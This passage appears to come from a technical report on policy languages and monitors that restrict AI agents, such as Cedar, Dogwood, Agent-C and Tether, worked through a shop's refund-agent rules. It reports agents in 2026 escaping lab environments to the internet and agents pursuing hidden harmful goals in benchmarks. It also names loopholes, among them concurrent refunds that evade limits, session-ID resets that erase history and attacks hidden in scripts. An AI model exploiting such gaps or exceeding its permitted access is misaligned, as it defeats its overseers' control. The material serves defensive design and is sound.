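enforce
  invoke_action(ask_manager)
end
```

The trigger is an event, which can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. Developers can add other events, such as a self-driving car detecting a red light. The lines under "check" are predicates, conditions that are either true or false, and "!" means "not". If every predicate is true when the event occurs, AgentSpec carries out the response under "enforce".

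A rule can trigger one of four responses. It can end the task ("stop"), ask the user whether to go ahead ("user_inspection"), run an action chosen in advance ("invoke_action"), or tell the model which rule it was about to break and have it plan again ("llm_self_examine"). The last response leaves the decision with the model. The shop should not use "user_inspection" for R2, because the user of a support agent is the customer, who will readily confirm a $300 refund. The rule above sends the request to a manager instead.

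Each predicate is an ordinary Python function that takes the user's request and a record of the agent's steps so far. It can test anything a program can compute, but a solver given only the predicates' names cannot infer that every refund satisfying "amount_over_500" also satisfies "amount_over_250".

AgentSpec also lacks Cedar's conventions for combining rules. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead. If several rules apply, AgentSpec carries out all their responses, and its definition does not rank those responses. When one rule stops the task and another requires confirmation, the outcome may depend on which comes first.

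### How well AgentSpec's rules worked

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, the first of which writes and runs code. They gave this agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories such as copying sensitive files, and wrote one rule per category. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, which the counts support only if we leave out two categories, with 58 programs, in which the agent ran code but had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Most of the remaining misses involved side-channel weaknesses, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing. The rule for these flagged only three of 25 programs. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs in the role of the user and let about one in six through as harmless.

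The second agent controls a household robot. One of its hazardous tasks was to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with 12 handwritten rules it completed none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allowed the robot to pour liquid only onto a list of objects that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks.

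For driving, the test used eight scenarios in which a self-driving system had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or got stuck. The responses here change how the car drives. For example, one rule sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. Every run complied when the test used rules from an earlier project on the same scenarios.

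The rules added little delay. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds, while the code and robot tasks took 10 to 25 seconds on average. But the people who wrote the rules knew which hazards the tests contained, so the results show only that AgentSpec can express and enforce rules for known hazards. They don't show how well it handles unanticipated ones.

Wang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, write the rules. For the code agent and the robot, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. For driving, they gave o1 no examples, and its rules prevented the violation in five of the eight scenarios.

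For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% (the share of interventions that were justified) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of hazards that the rules caught). By these figures, the rules missed about 29% of the hazardous tasks. Elsewhere the paper gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which contradicts the recall figure. The lower figure, 70.96%, is the safer one to rely on.

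Some of o1's rules were too narrow and others too broad. One rule protected only the system files that appeared in its examples. Another, meant to prevent spills, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and a policy owner could catch these three by reading the rules.

### When a language model judges the conditions

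The shop already uses a model to label safety reports, because code cannot recognise them reliably. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also leaves such judgements to a language model. The system, RvLLM, checks the output of other language models against if-then rules. An expert writes these rules in the system's Expert Specification Language (ESL) and defines each predicate in plain English.

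Their example is a Singapore law against chewing gum on railway premises:

InRailway(*x*) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(*x*)

This means that if a person *x* is on railway premises, *x* does not chew gum. The English definition of ChewGum also covers attempts. A model reads a text and marks each predicate true, false or unknown for each person in it. In one story, Alex is chewing gum on a train when a jolt sends the gum onto a stranger's shirt. The correct values are true for both people being on railway premises, true for Alex chewing gum, and unknown for the stranger chewing gum. An ordinary program then applies the rule to these values and finds that Alex broke it.

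Zhang and colleagues tried RvLLM alongside several models that were looking for violations of this law. RvLLM raised their detection rates by between 15.7% and 50.2%, depending on the model. In a test on algebraic inequalities, where the experts' rules covered only part of the subject, it detected 52.2% of the wrong solutions.

The logical step is exact, but it starts from judgements that may be wrong. If a model judges each predicate correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both predicates in a two-predicate rule right only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). A customer can also word a message to mislead the model. Analysing the rules cannot remove these errors, so the company has to measure them on real messages, as the shop does with its safety labels. In ESL, the model makes a new judgement every time it evaluates a predicate, whereas in AgentSpec a model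 may write the predicate's code, which a developer can read once before using it.

The drafter must also decide what happens when a value is unknown. In RvLLM's simpler mode, a rule raises no alarm when information is missing. That is reasonable for a tool that checks text for mistakes, but the shop's monitor should hold back a refund until it has the missing information.

### Choosing a language for the shop

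R1, R2 and R6 depend on an amount and on facts that the shop's systems already record. Cedar is the best choice for these rules because it can express them completely and a solver can later search them for mistakes. If Cedar denies a refund above $250 because it lacks an approval, the shop's software can still send the refund to a manager.

Rego makes more sense for a company that already uses Open Policy Agent, or whose rules have to search through complicated data. CEL suits a product that already has a permission system and only needs a way to write conditions. AgentSpec is a better fit when blocking an action may be dangerous, as it can be for a car in traffic.

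A model should judge a condition only when no system records the relevant fact, and preferably only in rules where a mistake does little harm. The safety label in R3 only partly meets this test. If the model wrongly labels an ordinary complaint as a safety report, the refund must still satisfy R1 or R2. If it misses a real report, the customer may wait for a refund that the shop owes.

### Deadlines, totals and history

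The other three rules are harder to write in either design. Cedar can express the comparison in R4 as a forbid rule, with the 30-day total as a fact in the context:

```
when { context.refunded30Days + context.input.cents > 100000 }
```

But the rule does not define how the payment service calculates that total. A solver would treat it as an arbitrary number and could not detect that the service had left out refunds by human staff. The rule can also fail when requests arrive at the same moment. Suppose a customer has received $700 and two requests arrive together for $200 each. Both checks may read a total of $700 and allow the refund, and the customer ends up with $1,100.

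R5 has a similar problem in Cedar, because other software must record that the agent has read payment details and pass this fact along with every email request. In AgentSpec, a predicate can search the agent's earlier steps to see whether it has read them. The part of R5 that depends on history is then written in Python, which a solver cannot examine. This method does not help with R4, because the record of the agent's current task leaves out refunds from earlier conversations and refunds made by staff.

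R3 is the worst fit for Cedar, which cannot express obligations. AgentSpec comes closer, because the arrival of a safety report could trigger the refund. But none of its general events is triggered when an hour has passed, so if the payment fails, no rule will run at the deadline unless a developer has added a timer.

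## Writing rules about sequences of actions and the movement of data

R4 and R5 depend on earlier events, which Cedar keeps no record of. Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* notes that audits and automated reasoning both rely on this. The shop's own software can supply the missing facts, but then the history-dependent part of each rule is ordinary program code, which the policy's owner probably cannot read.

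Harmful sequences often consist of calls that look fine one at a time. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and transfers money to it. In another example, an agent approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

Three recent designs let rules depend on earlier events. Dogwood keeps a log of events that rules can refer to. Agent-C checks a tool call against the history of events while the model is still generating the call. Tether attaches labels to data and updates the labels as an agent reads, copies and sends the data.

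### Dogwood's conditions on past events

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026. It builds on Cedar, so any valid Cedar policy also works in Dogwood. Both languages deny requests by default and let prohibitions override permissions. A Dogwood rule can also have a "when temporal" clause that sets conditions on earlier events. AgentCore records a request event when an agent asks for a tool call, a response event when a permitted call completes, and an error event when a policy denies the call.

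The language came with four operators for common conditions:

- "formerly" tests whether a matching event happened within a given time window.
- "count_within" counts the matching events in the window.
- "count_distinct_within" counts different values, such as the number of different customers the agent has refunded.
- "sum_within" adds up a number from the matching events, such as the amounts of refunds.

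These operators are shorthand for formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. In a temporal logic, a statement is true or false at a particular point in a sequence of events. "Metric" means that a formula can limit the time between events, and "first-order" means that it can use variables to match values across events. For example, a sample rule in AWS's documentation guards against made-up account numbers by permitting a transfer only if a balance look-up in the past hour returned the same account number.

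To define the operators exactly, number the events 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the current request, *i*. In the standard definitions:

- "formerly within *w* A" is true if A holds at some event *j* ≤ *i* that happened at most *w* before event *i*.
- "B since within *w* A" is true if A holds at some such event *j*, and B holds at every event after *j*, up to and including *i*.

AWS uses "since" to make an approval valid only once. Its sample rule for a bank allows a large trade if no trade has completed since an adviser's last approval, so the first trade after the approval uses it up. The shop needs a similar condition for R2, because its owner decided that one approval covers one refund.

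Both definitions refer only to the past and present, so the monitor can evaluate them when a request arrives. The monitor puts the result into a field of the Cedar context, and Cedar then decides as usual.

### R4 and five refunds at once

Written out in full, without the shorthand, R4 looks like this:

```
// R4
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource is CustomerAccount
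)
when temporal {
  exists (total: Long). (
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (e: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 720h (
        Action::"IssueRefund"::request{
          input.cents: cents, eventResource: resource
        } && tp(e)
      ))
    ) == total && total > 100000
  )
};
```

The rule finds every refund request for the same customer account in the past 720 hours (30 days) and adds up the amounts. If the total exceeds 100,000 cents, it forbids the refund. The variable "e" identifies the event. Without it, two refunds of $250 would have the same value for "cents" and count only once. The total already includes the current request, because AgentCore counts it whenever a condition refers to the action under review. A drafter who added the new amount again would count it twice, making the effective limit too low.

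The word "request" in the middle of the rule is easy to get wrong. Suppose the drafter had summed response events instead, meaning completed refunds, and then added the new amount. A verified customer with no earlier refunds asks for five refunds of $250, and the agent requests all five at once. R1 permits each of them. No payment has completed when the monitor checks them, so the results are as follows:

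| Request | Completed refunds plus this one | All requests so far, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250, allow | $250, allow |
| 2 | $250, allow | $500, allow |
| 3 | $250, allow | $750, allow |
| 4 | $250, allow | $1,000, allow |
| 5 | $250, allow | $1,250, deny |

If the rule sums completed refunds, all five pass and the customer receives $1,250, whereas if it sums requests, the monitor refuses the fifth. AWS explained the problem using three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 limit. AgentCore handles only one authorisation at a time in each session, but a rule that sums completed refunds can still fail because all five checks can finish before the first payment does. The drawback of summing requests is that a refund counts towards the limit even if the payment fails, so the agent may be unable to try again.

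AWS's rule for one-time approvals has the same weakness. It checks whether a trade has completed since the approval, so two large trades requested together can both use one approval. Replacing "response" with "request" would not fix this rule, because the current request would count as a trade since the approval and the monitor would block every large trade. A better rule would count the requests since the approval and allow only the first.

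Although Dogwood can express R4, AgentCore cannot enforce it as written. AgentCore limits each time window to 24 hours and keeps a separate history for each session. If a customer opened a second chat, their refund total would restart at zero, and refunds by human staff would never enter the history. The shop therefore has to keep the Cedar version of R4, with the total supplied by the payment service. To avoid the concurrency error, the payment service must reserve each refund against the customer's limit in the same step as it reads the total, and cancel the reservation if the payment fails.

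A company could also run Dogwood on its own servers and keep a longer history. But AWS published the first interpreter for trying out the language, not for production. InfoQ reports that a company would need trustworthy timestamps, proof of where each event came from, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories.

### R5 as a condition on the session

R5 suits AgentCore better, because the owner limited it to a single conversation:

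```
// R5
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"SendEmail",
  resource
)
when { context.outsideAddress }
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    Action::"LookUpOrder"::response{ output.paymentDetails: true }
};
```

The shop gives each conversation its own session and ends it within 24 hours. The order system marks any response that contains card or bank details. After such a response, the monitor blocks emails to outside addresses for the rest of the session.

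The caller supplies the session ID. The shop's software should set it, because an agent that could choose a new ID could erase its own history. AgentCore also ends open sessions when somebody adds or updates a temporal rule, and each new session begins with no history. The model may still have a customer's card details in its context, but R5 would now let it email an outside address. The shop should therefore end open conversations whenever it changes these rules.

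### What Dogwood gave up

At release, Cedar's analysis tools could not handle Dogwood's temporal conditions. A solver could still treat R5's condition as an arbitrary true-or-false value, but it could not determine which sequences of calls make the condition true.

This loss matters because temporal rules are hard to get right, even for the vendor. According to AWS's post on the banking agent, the agent should lose access to trading 15 minutes after its last contact with an adviser. The sample rule does the reverse, permitting trades only if there has been no contact in the past 15 minutes. Another rule should cap the total value of trades in a session at $60,000, but it adds up amounts from requests for market prices instead of trades. Even with a correct total, the cap would fail because AWS wrote it as a permission, and a separate rule permits any trade below $25,000. One permission is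 enough to allow a trade, so the agent could make any number of $24,000 trades. Limits such as R4 should therefore be written as prohibitions.

A solver that took the history into account could find all three mistakes. AWS has since moved in this direction with Greenlight, which entered preview in December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service finds paths to resources outside an agent's approved access. Frank Dickson adds in CBINEWS that Greenlight's solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools, and that rules can depend on earlier events. It is unclear whether this covers running totals like the one in R4.

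Dogwood also did not support deadlines at release. AWS put liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually, on its roadmap. R3 is slightly easier to check than a pure liveness property because a program with a clock can detect a breach after an hour, whereas a refund due "eventually" can never be proved late. However, that program would need to run when the hour ends, and Dogwood's rules run only when the agent requests a call.

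### Checking a call while the model writes it

A monitor such as AgentCore waits for a complete tool call and then allows or denies it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks the call earlier and helps the model find an alternative. Developers write rules with four main terms: Before, After, Forall and Exists. The rules can specify the sequence of calls, compare values across calls and query the tools' data, for example to find out who owns an order.

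In one test, a customer called Sofia Li wanted to return a camera and gave an order number. The store's policy requires the agent to confirm a user's identity first. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, which uses another language model to judge compliance, looked up the order immediately and disclosed its details. Agent-C's rule allows the look-up only if the order exists and an earlier call has found its owner by email address.

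Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. As the model begins to write the look-up call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the unfinished text as a proposed tool call.
2. It fetches any facts the rules need, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and asks a solver whether the record would still satisfy every rule.
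4. If not, it goes back and has the model choose different text, with a penalty on the choice that caused the violation.
5. It repeats this until the call complies or it reaches a limit on retries.

With models whose weights are public, Agent-C can replace part of a call, such as one argument. Commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole new call. In both cases, a call that breaks a rule never reaches the tool.

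Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, including some with malicious users. They measured conformance, meaning how often agents followed the rules on using tools. Agents with open-weight models and no protection averaged 37.8%. DynaGuard raised this to 73.8%, AgentSpec to 82.3% and Agent-C to 100%. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% and GPT-5 83.7%, and Agent-C brought both to 100%. On the retail tasks with malicious users, unprotected Sonnet 4.5 behaved harmfully more than 20% of the time, and Agent-C eliminated this.

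The agents also completed more tasks. Sonnet's success rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%, and GPT-5's from 66.1% to 70.6%. On the retail tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B improved from 25.5% to 53.3%, compared with 37.4% under AgentSpec and 9.6% under DynaGuard. Part of the gain comes from counting a task as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking the policy. An agent that previously reached the right result by a forbidden route failed, but it succeeds if it now gets there by a permitted one. Still, the result contrasts with the losses that Kang and colleagues saw when they added simple checks to Sonnet 4.6, and it suggests that helping a model find a permitted call is better than only refusing the forbidden one.

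The 100% conformance is what we should expect if the software works, because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its formal rules. It is not evidence that those rules match the policy. In one of the paper's own examples, the store allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the formal rule accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card". The rule does not require the card to exist or to belong to the customer, although Kamath and colleagues call the translation faithful. A fraudster who cannot redirect a refund to another PayPal account might be able to send it to somebody else's gift card, unless the refund tool has its own check.

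### Labels that move with the data

Dogwood and Agent-C record an agent's actions, which makes rules about where information went awkward to express. If an agent copies a confidential file to a temporary file, copies that to a report and uploads the report, an event-based rule has to trace the report back through both copies. Sistla and colleagues point out that such a rule covers only a fixed number of steps, so an agent could evade it with one more copy. Their system, Tether, built at Google DeepMind and published in November 2026, handles any number of copies by labelling the data.

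The labels have an order. For confidentiality, Tether's main example uses Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. A second scale, Trusted < Untrusted, records whether data comes from a reliable source, and each item gets one label from each scale. When data from several sources is combined, the result gets the highest of the sources' labels on each scale. Sistla and colleagues write this operation as ⊔, so Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive.

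Tether keeps track of three things: the agent's privilege level (ordinary user or administrator), a label *T* for everything the agent has read into its context, and a label σ(*r*) for each file or network address *r*. The main actions change the labels as follows:

| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read *r* | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) |
| Write to *r* | σ(*r*) becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ *T* |
| Copy *r* to *d* | σ(*d*) becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ the label of the folder that contains *d* |
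| Send or upload | No change |

Reading can raise *T* but never lower it, because the agent may use what it has read in anything it writes later. Copying a file does not affect *T*, since the contents never enter the model's context. An agent can therefore back up a secret file and still send an unrelated message. If Tether denies an action, no labels change.

Each rule names a type of action, tests the labels and returns "allow" or "deny". As in Cedar, a single "deny" blocks the action whatever the other rules return. If no rule matches, the policy's default applies. For example, if the shop adds a rule that allows all emails to its courier company, R5 still denies them once the agent has read a customer's card details.

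For R5, the shop needs only two labels, Public < Payment. The order system labels any record with card or bank details as Payment. In Tether's notation, treating email addresses as network destinations, R5 becomes two rules:

```
rule no_payment_email :
  on sendNet(dest)
  if Taint ⊑ Public ∨ dest ∈ CompanyAddresses
  then allow else deny "payment data"

rule no_payment_attachment :
  on uploadNet(file, dest)
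  if (Taint ⊔ σ[file, content]) ⊑ Public
     ∨ dest ∈ CompanyAddresses
  then allow else deny "payment data"
```

"Taint" is the label *T*, "⊑" means "is no higher than", and "∨" means "or". At the start of a conversation, *T* is Public, so the agent may email a customer. After an order look-up returns card details, *T* becomes Payment, and the same email fails the first rule. An email to a colleague still passes because the address belongs to the company.

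The second rule covers a case that the Dogwood version misses. Suppose the agent writes card details to notes.txt, which then carries the label Payment. The next day, in a new conversation, *T* is Public again, and the agent tries to send the file to an outside address. Dogwood allows this because it finds no look-up in the new session, but Tether denies it, provided the monitor has kept the file labels overnight. The owner approved R5 only for the rest of a conversation, so the drafter should ask the owner before adding this protection.

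Tether cannot replace Cedar for the other rules. Its conditions can compare labels and test whether an item belongs to a set, but not do arithmetic, so it cannot state the $250 limit in R1 or the total in R4.

### How Tether performed

Tether is mainly used for agents that run commands on a computer, where a short command may start a program with many effects. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back network traffic until the rules allow it. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a movement of data between them, even if no data moved. This prevents some leaks but causes some false alarms.

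Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering in simulated production systems. In the harmful runs, the agent pursued a hidden second goal alongside its assigned task. The researchers used the same rules throughout but set the labels and permitted addresses for each task.

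| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, and seven involved undeclared outside addresses. The researchers consider these denials correct. In the other 17, the agent had opened secret files, for example by searching the whole disk for a word, and Tether blocked its later actions.

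The comparison system was Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed actions. It caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given Tether's written rules, it caught 89.2% and blocked 3.5%, a lower false-alarm rate than Tether's 4.7% overall. Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line does not show what a script will do.

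The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether can follow every action. The researchers left out runs they could not replay, for example because an outside service was unavailable. Of the runs they could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required somebody to judge the content of the agent's work. For example, an agent that inserts a malicious line into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about the movement of data. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases, which Tether can detect and block but cannot follow. Blocking them all would stop attacks but also ordinary work, and the false-alarm rates in the table don't count that blocked work.

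The researchers also improved the shared rules by running drafts on benchmark recordings and revising them. They did not use the hidden goals when they set the labels for each task, but they did tune the shared rules on some of the test material. A company with different tasks should therefore expect more false alarms at first, and possibly some missed attacks.

### Choosing among the three

Of the three, Dogwood is the most expressive for time limits and totals, Agent-C for checks against a tool's data, and Tether for information that passes through several files. None of them can enforce R3 on its own.

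| | Dogwood | Agent-C | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | Yes, but AgentCore's 24-hour sessions are too short | Only with a total from the payment service | No |
| R5 | Yes, within a session | Yes, from the record of earlier calls | Yes, including through saved files |
| Main run-time cost | Searching the event log | Solver queries and rewritten calls | Running and tracing every command |
| Analysis before use | Not with Cedar's tools at release | Possible in principle, since the rules translate into logic | Proofs that cover runs of any length |

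The run-time overheads are hard to compare because the three systems do different work. Dogwood's checks can slow down as the event log grows, and AgentCore limits this by allowing at most 25 temporal rules per policy engine and three temporal operators per rule. Agent-C may have to generate a call several times, which adds the most overhead with commercial models because it has to repeat the whole call. Tether's tracing tool noticeably slowed the experiments, though Sistla and colleagues expect a faster one to help.

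Tether has the strongest analysis, including machine-checked proofs that secret data never leaves the local network under its benchmark policy. These proofs are feasible partly because Tether reduces an agent's behaviour to 11 kinds of action and a small set of labels. Adding amounts and clock times would make such proofs harder.

The shop should write R5 in Dogwood, since its tools already send structured calls and it doesn't need to trace commands. If the agent later gets permission to save files or run programs, labels like Tether's would be worth the extra work. R4 stays in Cedar, with reservations in the payment service. For R3, the shop needs a timer that starts when a safety report arrives and alerts a member of staff if the refund has not gone out within an hour.

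## Compiling the rules and placing the check

Software has to translate a rule's text once into a form for deciding requests and once into a formula that a solver can examine. R2, which permits refunds above $250 with a manager's approval, is short enough to follow through the whole process.

### R2 from text to decision and formula

The parser reads the text and works out which operator applies to which parts. As Cutler and colleagues describe, Cedar then sets the effect ("permit") aside and joins the scope and the conditions into one expression that is either true or false. For R2, the result is:

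```
principal == Agent::"support"
&& action == Action::"IssueRefund"
&& resource is CustomerAccount
&& (context.input.cents > 25000 && context.approved)
```

The validator then compares this expression with the schema. The shop's entry for refunds looks like this, where "Long" means a whole number and "Bool" means true or false:

```
action IssueRefund appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [CustomerAccount],
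  context: {
    input: { cents: Long },
    verified: Bool,
    approved: Bool,
    refunded30Days: Long
  }
};
```

The validator checks R2 once for every action in the schema, each time with that action's name filled in. The output is a type for each case:

| Action | Type of R2's expression |
|---|---|
| IssueRefund | True or false, depending on the request |
| SendEmail, LookUpOrder, VerifyIdentity | Always false |

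For an email, the test of the action's name always fails, so the validator ignores the rest of the expression. Otherwise it would raise a false alarm, because an email request has no "cents" field. If the drafter had typed "context.aproved", the check for IssueRefund would fail. The validator also warns the drafter about any rule that is false for every action, because it does nothing.

To decide a request, Cedar's engine fills in the actual values. Suppose a manager has approved a $300 refund for a customer with no earlier refunds:

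```
principal == Agent::"support"      true
action == Action::"IssueRefund"    true
resource is CustomerAccount        true
30000 > 25000                      true
context.approved                   true

Decision: allow      Determining rule: R2
```

In a sample application modelled on Google Drive, the median decision took only 4 microseconds with five each of users, groups, documents and folders, and 5 microseconds with 50 of each.

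For the solver, Cedar translates the same expression but leaves the values open. Slightly simplified, R2 becomes:

```
(declare-const principal Agent)
(declare-const cents (_ BitVec 64))
(declare-const approved Bool)

(and (= principal (Agent "support"))
     (bvslt (_ bv25000 64) cents)
     approved)
```

The first three lines introduce the unknowns, and "bvslt" means "is less than" for 64-bit numbers. The formula omits the tests of the action and resource because it covers only refund requests. To check whether R2 can ever permit a refund without approval, a program adds "(not approved)". The solver returns "unsat", which means no values satisfy the formula.

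Rules about groups are harder to translate. If R2 accepted approvals only from certain teams of managers, the solver might return a counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar's data never contains such a loop, so this would be a false alarm. A general rule that no team may contain itself would exclude the loop, but the solver can fail to decide queries that include statements about all possible teams. Cedar instead adds the restriction only for the users and teams that the policy rule refers to, which is enough because no others can affect the result.

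### Why the two translations must agree

The engine enforces one translation and the solver examines the other. If they differ, the solver's proof is about a policy that nobody enforces.

R4 shows how this could happen. It adds the new refund to the customer's 30-day total and forbids the refund if the sum exceeds 100,000 cents. If a translator wrote the formula with integers of unlimited size, the solver would prove that R4 blocks every refund above $1,000. But Cedar's integers have 64 bits, and a sum above 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 causes an error. If the agent requested a refund of exactly that many cents for a customer whose 30-day total was already above zero, R4 would produce an error and Cedar would skip the rule. The proof would therefore be wrong, although the shop would probably lose nothing because R2 still requires a manager to approve the refund.

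Cedar's formulas use 64-bit numbers and keep track of errors, so the solver can find this case. The drafter can then remove it by rewriting the condition:

```
context.input.cents > 100000 - context.refunded30Days
```

This version cannot overflow as long as the total is not negative.

### Cedar's model, engine and comparison tests

Cedar's developers wrote the language's core twice. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model written in Lean, which serves as the definition of the language, and a production engine written in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693, partly because the production code also contains a parser, optimisations and detailed error messages.

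They proved seven properties of the model. Four of them confirm Cedar's conventions for combining rules, such as default deny. The other three are:

- Cedar can skip rules that are irrelevant to a request without changing the decision.
- A rule that passes validation never causes a type error.
- Every function finishes.

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator. One made it run forever on inputs so unlikely that random testing had missed the bug.

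The proofs cover only the Lean model, so the developers use random tests to compare it with the Rust engine. A program generates rules, data and requests, sends them to both versions and reports any difference in the output. Each test runs for six hours a day and usually processes millions of inputs. The developers also test the Rust code directly, for example by checking that a rule is unchanged after the software prints it and parses it again.

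By 2024, this testing had found 21 bugs, ten of them through disagreements between the two versions. Sometimes the model was wrong. For example, it rejected "::", which is a valid internet address. In another case, the two versions measured the length of a text differently, and the developers dropped the feature because it confused users.

Millions of tests can still cover very little. In a typical run, 35.5% of the generated conditions were simply "true" or "false", which a new generator cut to 9.7%. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the tests missed. The most worrying was in the "in" operator of Cedar's Rust engine, which tests whether somebody belongs to a group. Because of this bug, a solver could have proved something about a rule for managers that the engine's decisions on some requests contradicted. The developers fixed it before releasing Cedar as open source.

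The evidence for agreement is therefore uneven. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that the solver's formulas match Cedar's definition, and were still working on the Lean version of that proof in 2024. The evidence that the Rust engine matches the definition comes only from tests. The parser has no Lean model, and the test of printing and parsing found six of the 21 bugs. If the parser misread R2, both translations could start from the same mistake and still agree. The risk for R2 is small because it uses only equality, one comparison and a true-or-false value, which random tests can easily cover.

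### One definition for both purposes

An embedded policy language avoids the comparison by using a single definition. Its rules are expressions in an existing programming language, and Tether's, for instance, are embedded in Lean. The numerical part of R2 could look like this:

```
def r2 (cents : Int) (approved : Bool) : Bool :=
  cents > 25000 && approved

theorem r2_needs_approval (cents : Int) :
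    r2 cents false = false := by simp [r2]
```

The theorem proves that the function "r2" returns false for every amount when there is no approval. The monitor can run that same function, so there is no second version that could differ from it.

Rules in plain logic can work the same way. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates rules for care robots into formulas. Its example is a longer version of the curtain rule, in which the robot must open the curtains even for an undressed user if the user is highly distressed. A reasoning program can test whether a set of these formulas is consistent. On the robot, the same formulas and the current facts determine what it must do.

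The exact meaning of each word matters in this approach. Troquard and colleagues read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open whether A holds when B is true. R6 forbids refunds above $500 unless a manager approves. On this reading, R6 doesn't itself permit an approved refund, so the shop also needs R2.

Cedar's developers considered running the Lean model in production. Speed was no obstacle, as the model's median decision took 6 microseconds in the comparison tests, compared with 10 for the Rust engine. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many common software libraries, and engineers investigating a failure might have to read C code generated by Lean. A bug in Lean's compiler could also create a security hole, as Disselkoen and colleagues point out, so using a single definition still requires trust in the compiler.

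The developers didn't prove the Rust code correct directly because they judged the tools for this too limited in 2024. That judgement may be out of date, since *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) uses one of those tools, Aeneas, on cryptographic software. For now, the shop can reasonably rely on Cedar's tests, because its own rules are simple and the drafter is much more likely to mistranslate a rule than the engine is to have a bug.

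### Where to put the monitor

Even a correct decision from the monitor is useless if the agent can act without requesting one. The shop can put the monitor inside the agent's program, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in a sandbox around the whole process.

| Place | Actions it sees | Actions it misses | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | Tool calls, with the conversation behind them | Anything done by other programs, including code the agent writes | The agent's program and all its plug-ins |
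| Gateway | Tool calls sent through it, with their arguments | Calls by any other route, and what a tool does after accepting a call | The gateway, the login system and the network settings |
| Sandbox | Access to files and networks by every program inside | Often the business meaning of a request, such as the amount of a refund | The operating system and the program that supervises the sandbox |

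A check inside the agent's program is the easiest to add, and it can use information that never leaves the program, such as the agent's earlier steps. But it runs in the same program as the agent it is supposed to restrain. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* notes that some of these programs let developers replace even core functions with plug-ins, and concludes that such a program cannot reliably protect its own checks. Checks spread across the code of many tools are also hard to audit, and a developer who adds a tool may forget to include a check.

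NVIDIA writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported in summer 2026 that agents had gone beyond their intended limits, in some cases by finding an unexpected route from a laboratory environment to the open internet. These agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the reports are limited evidence of how often a shop's agent would do this. They still show that a company cannot assume an agent will use only the routes its developers intended.

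### The AgentCore Gateway

AgentCore Gateway gives an agent one address for all its tools. It can present an ordinary web service as a tool in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Once a company attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits.

AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a refund of $450 through the gateway. The call arrives with a login token, a record from the login system of who is making the request. From these, the gateway builds the Cedar request:

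| Part of the request | Source | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | User ID in the token | user-123 |
| Action | Name of the tool | RefundTool__process_refund |
| Resource | The gateway | The refund gateway |
| Context | Arguments of the tool call | Order 12345, amount 450 |

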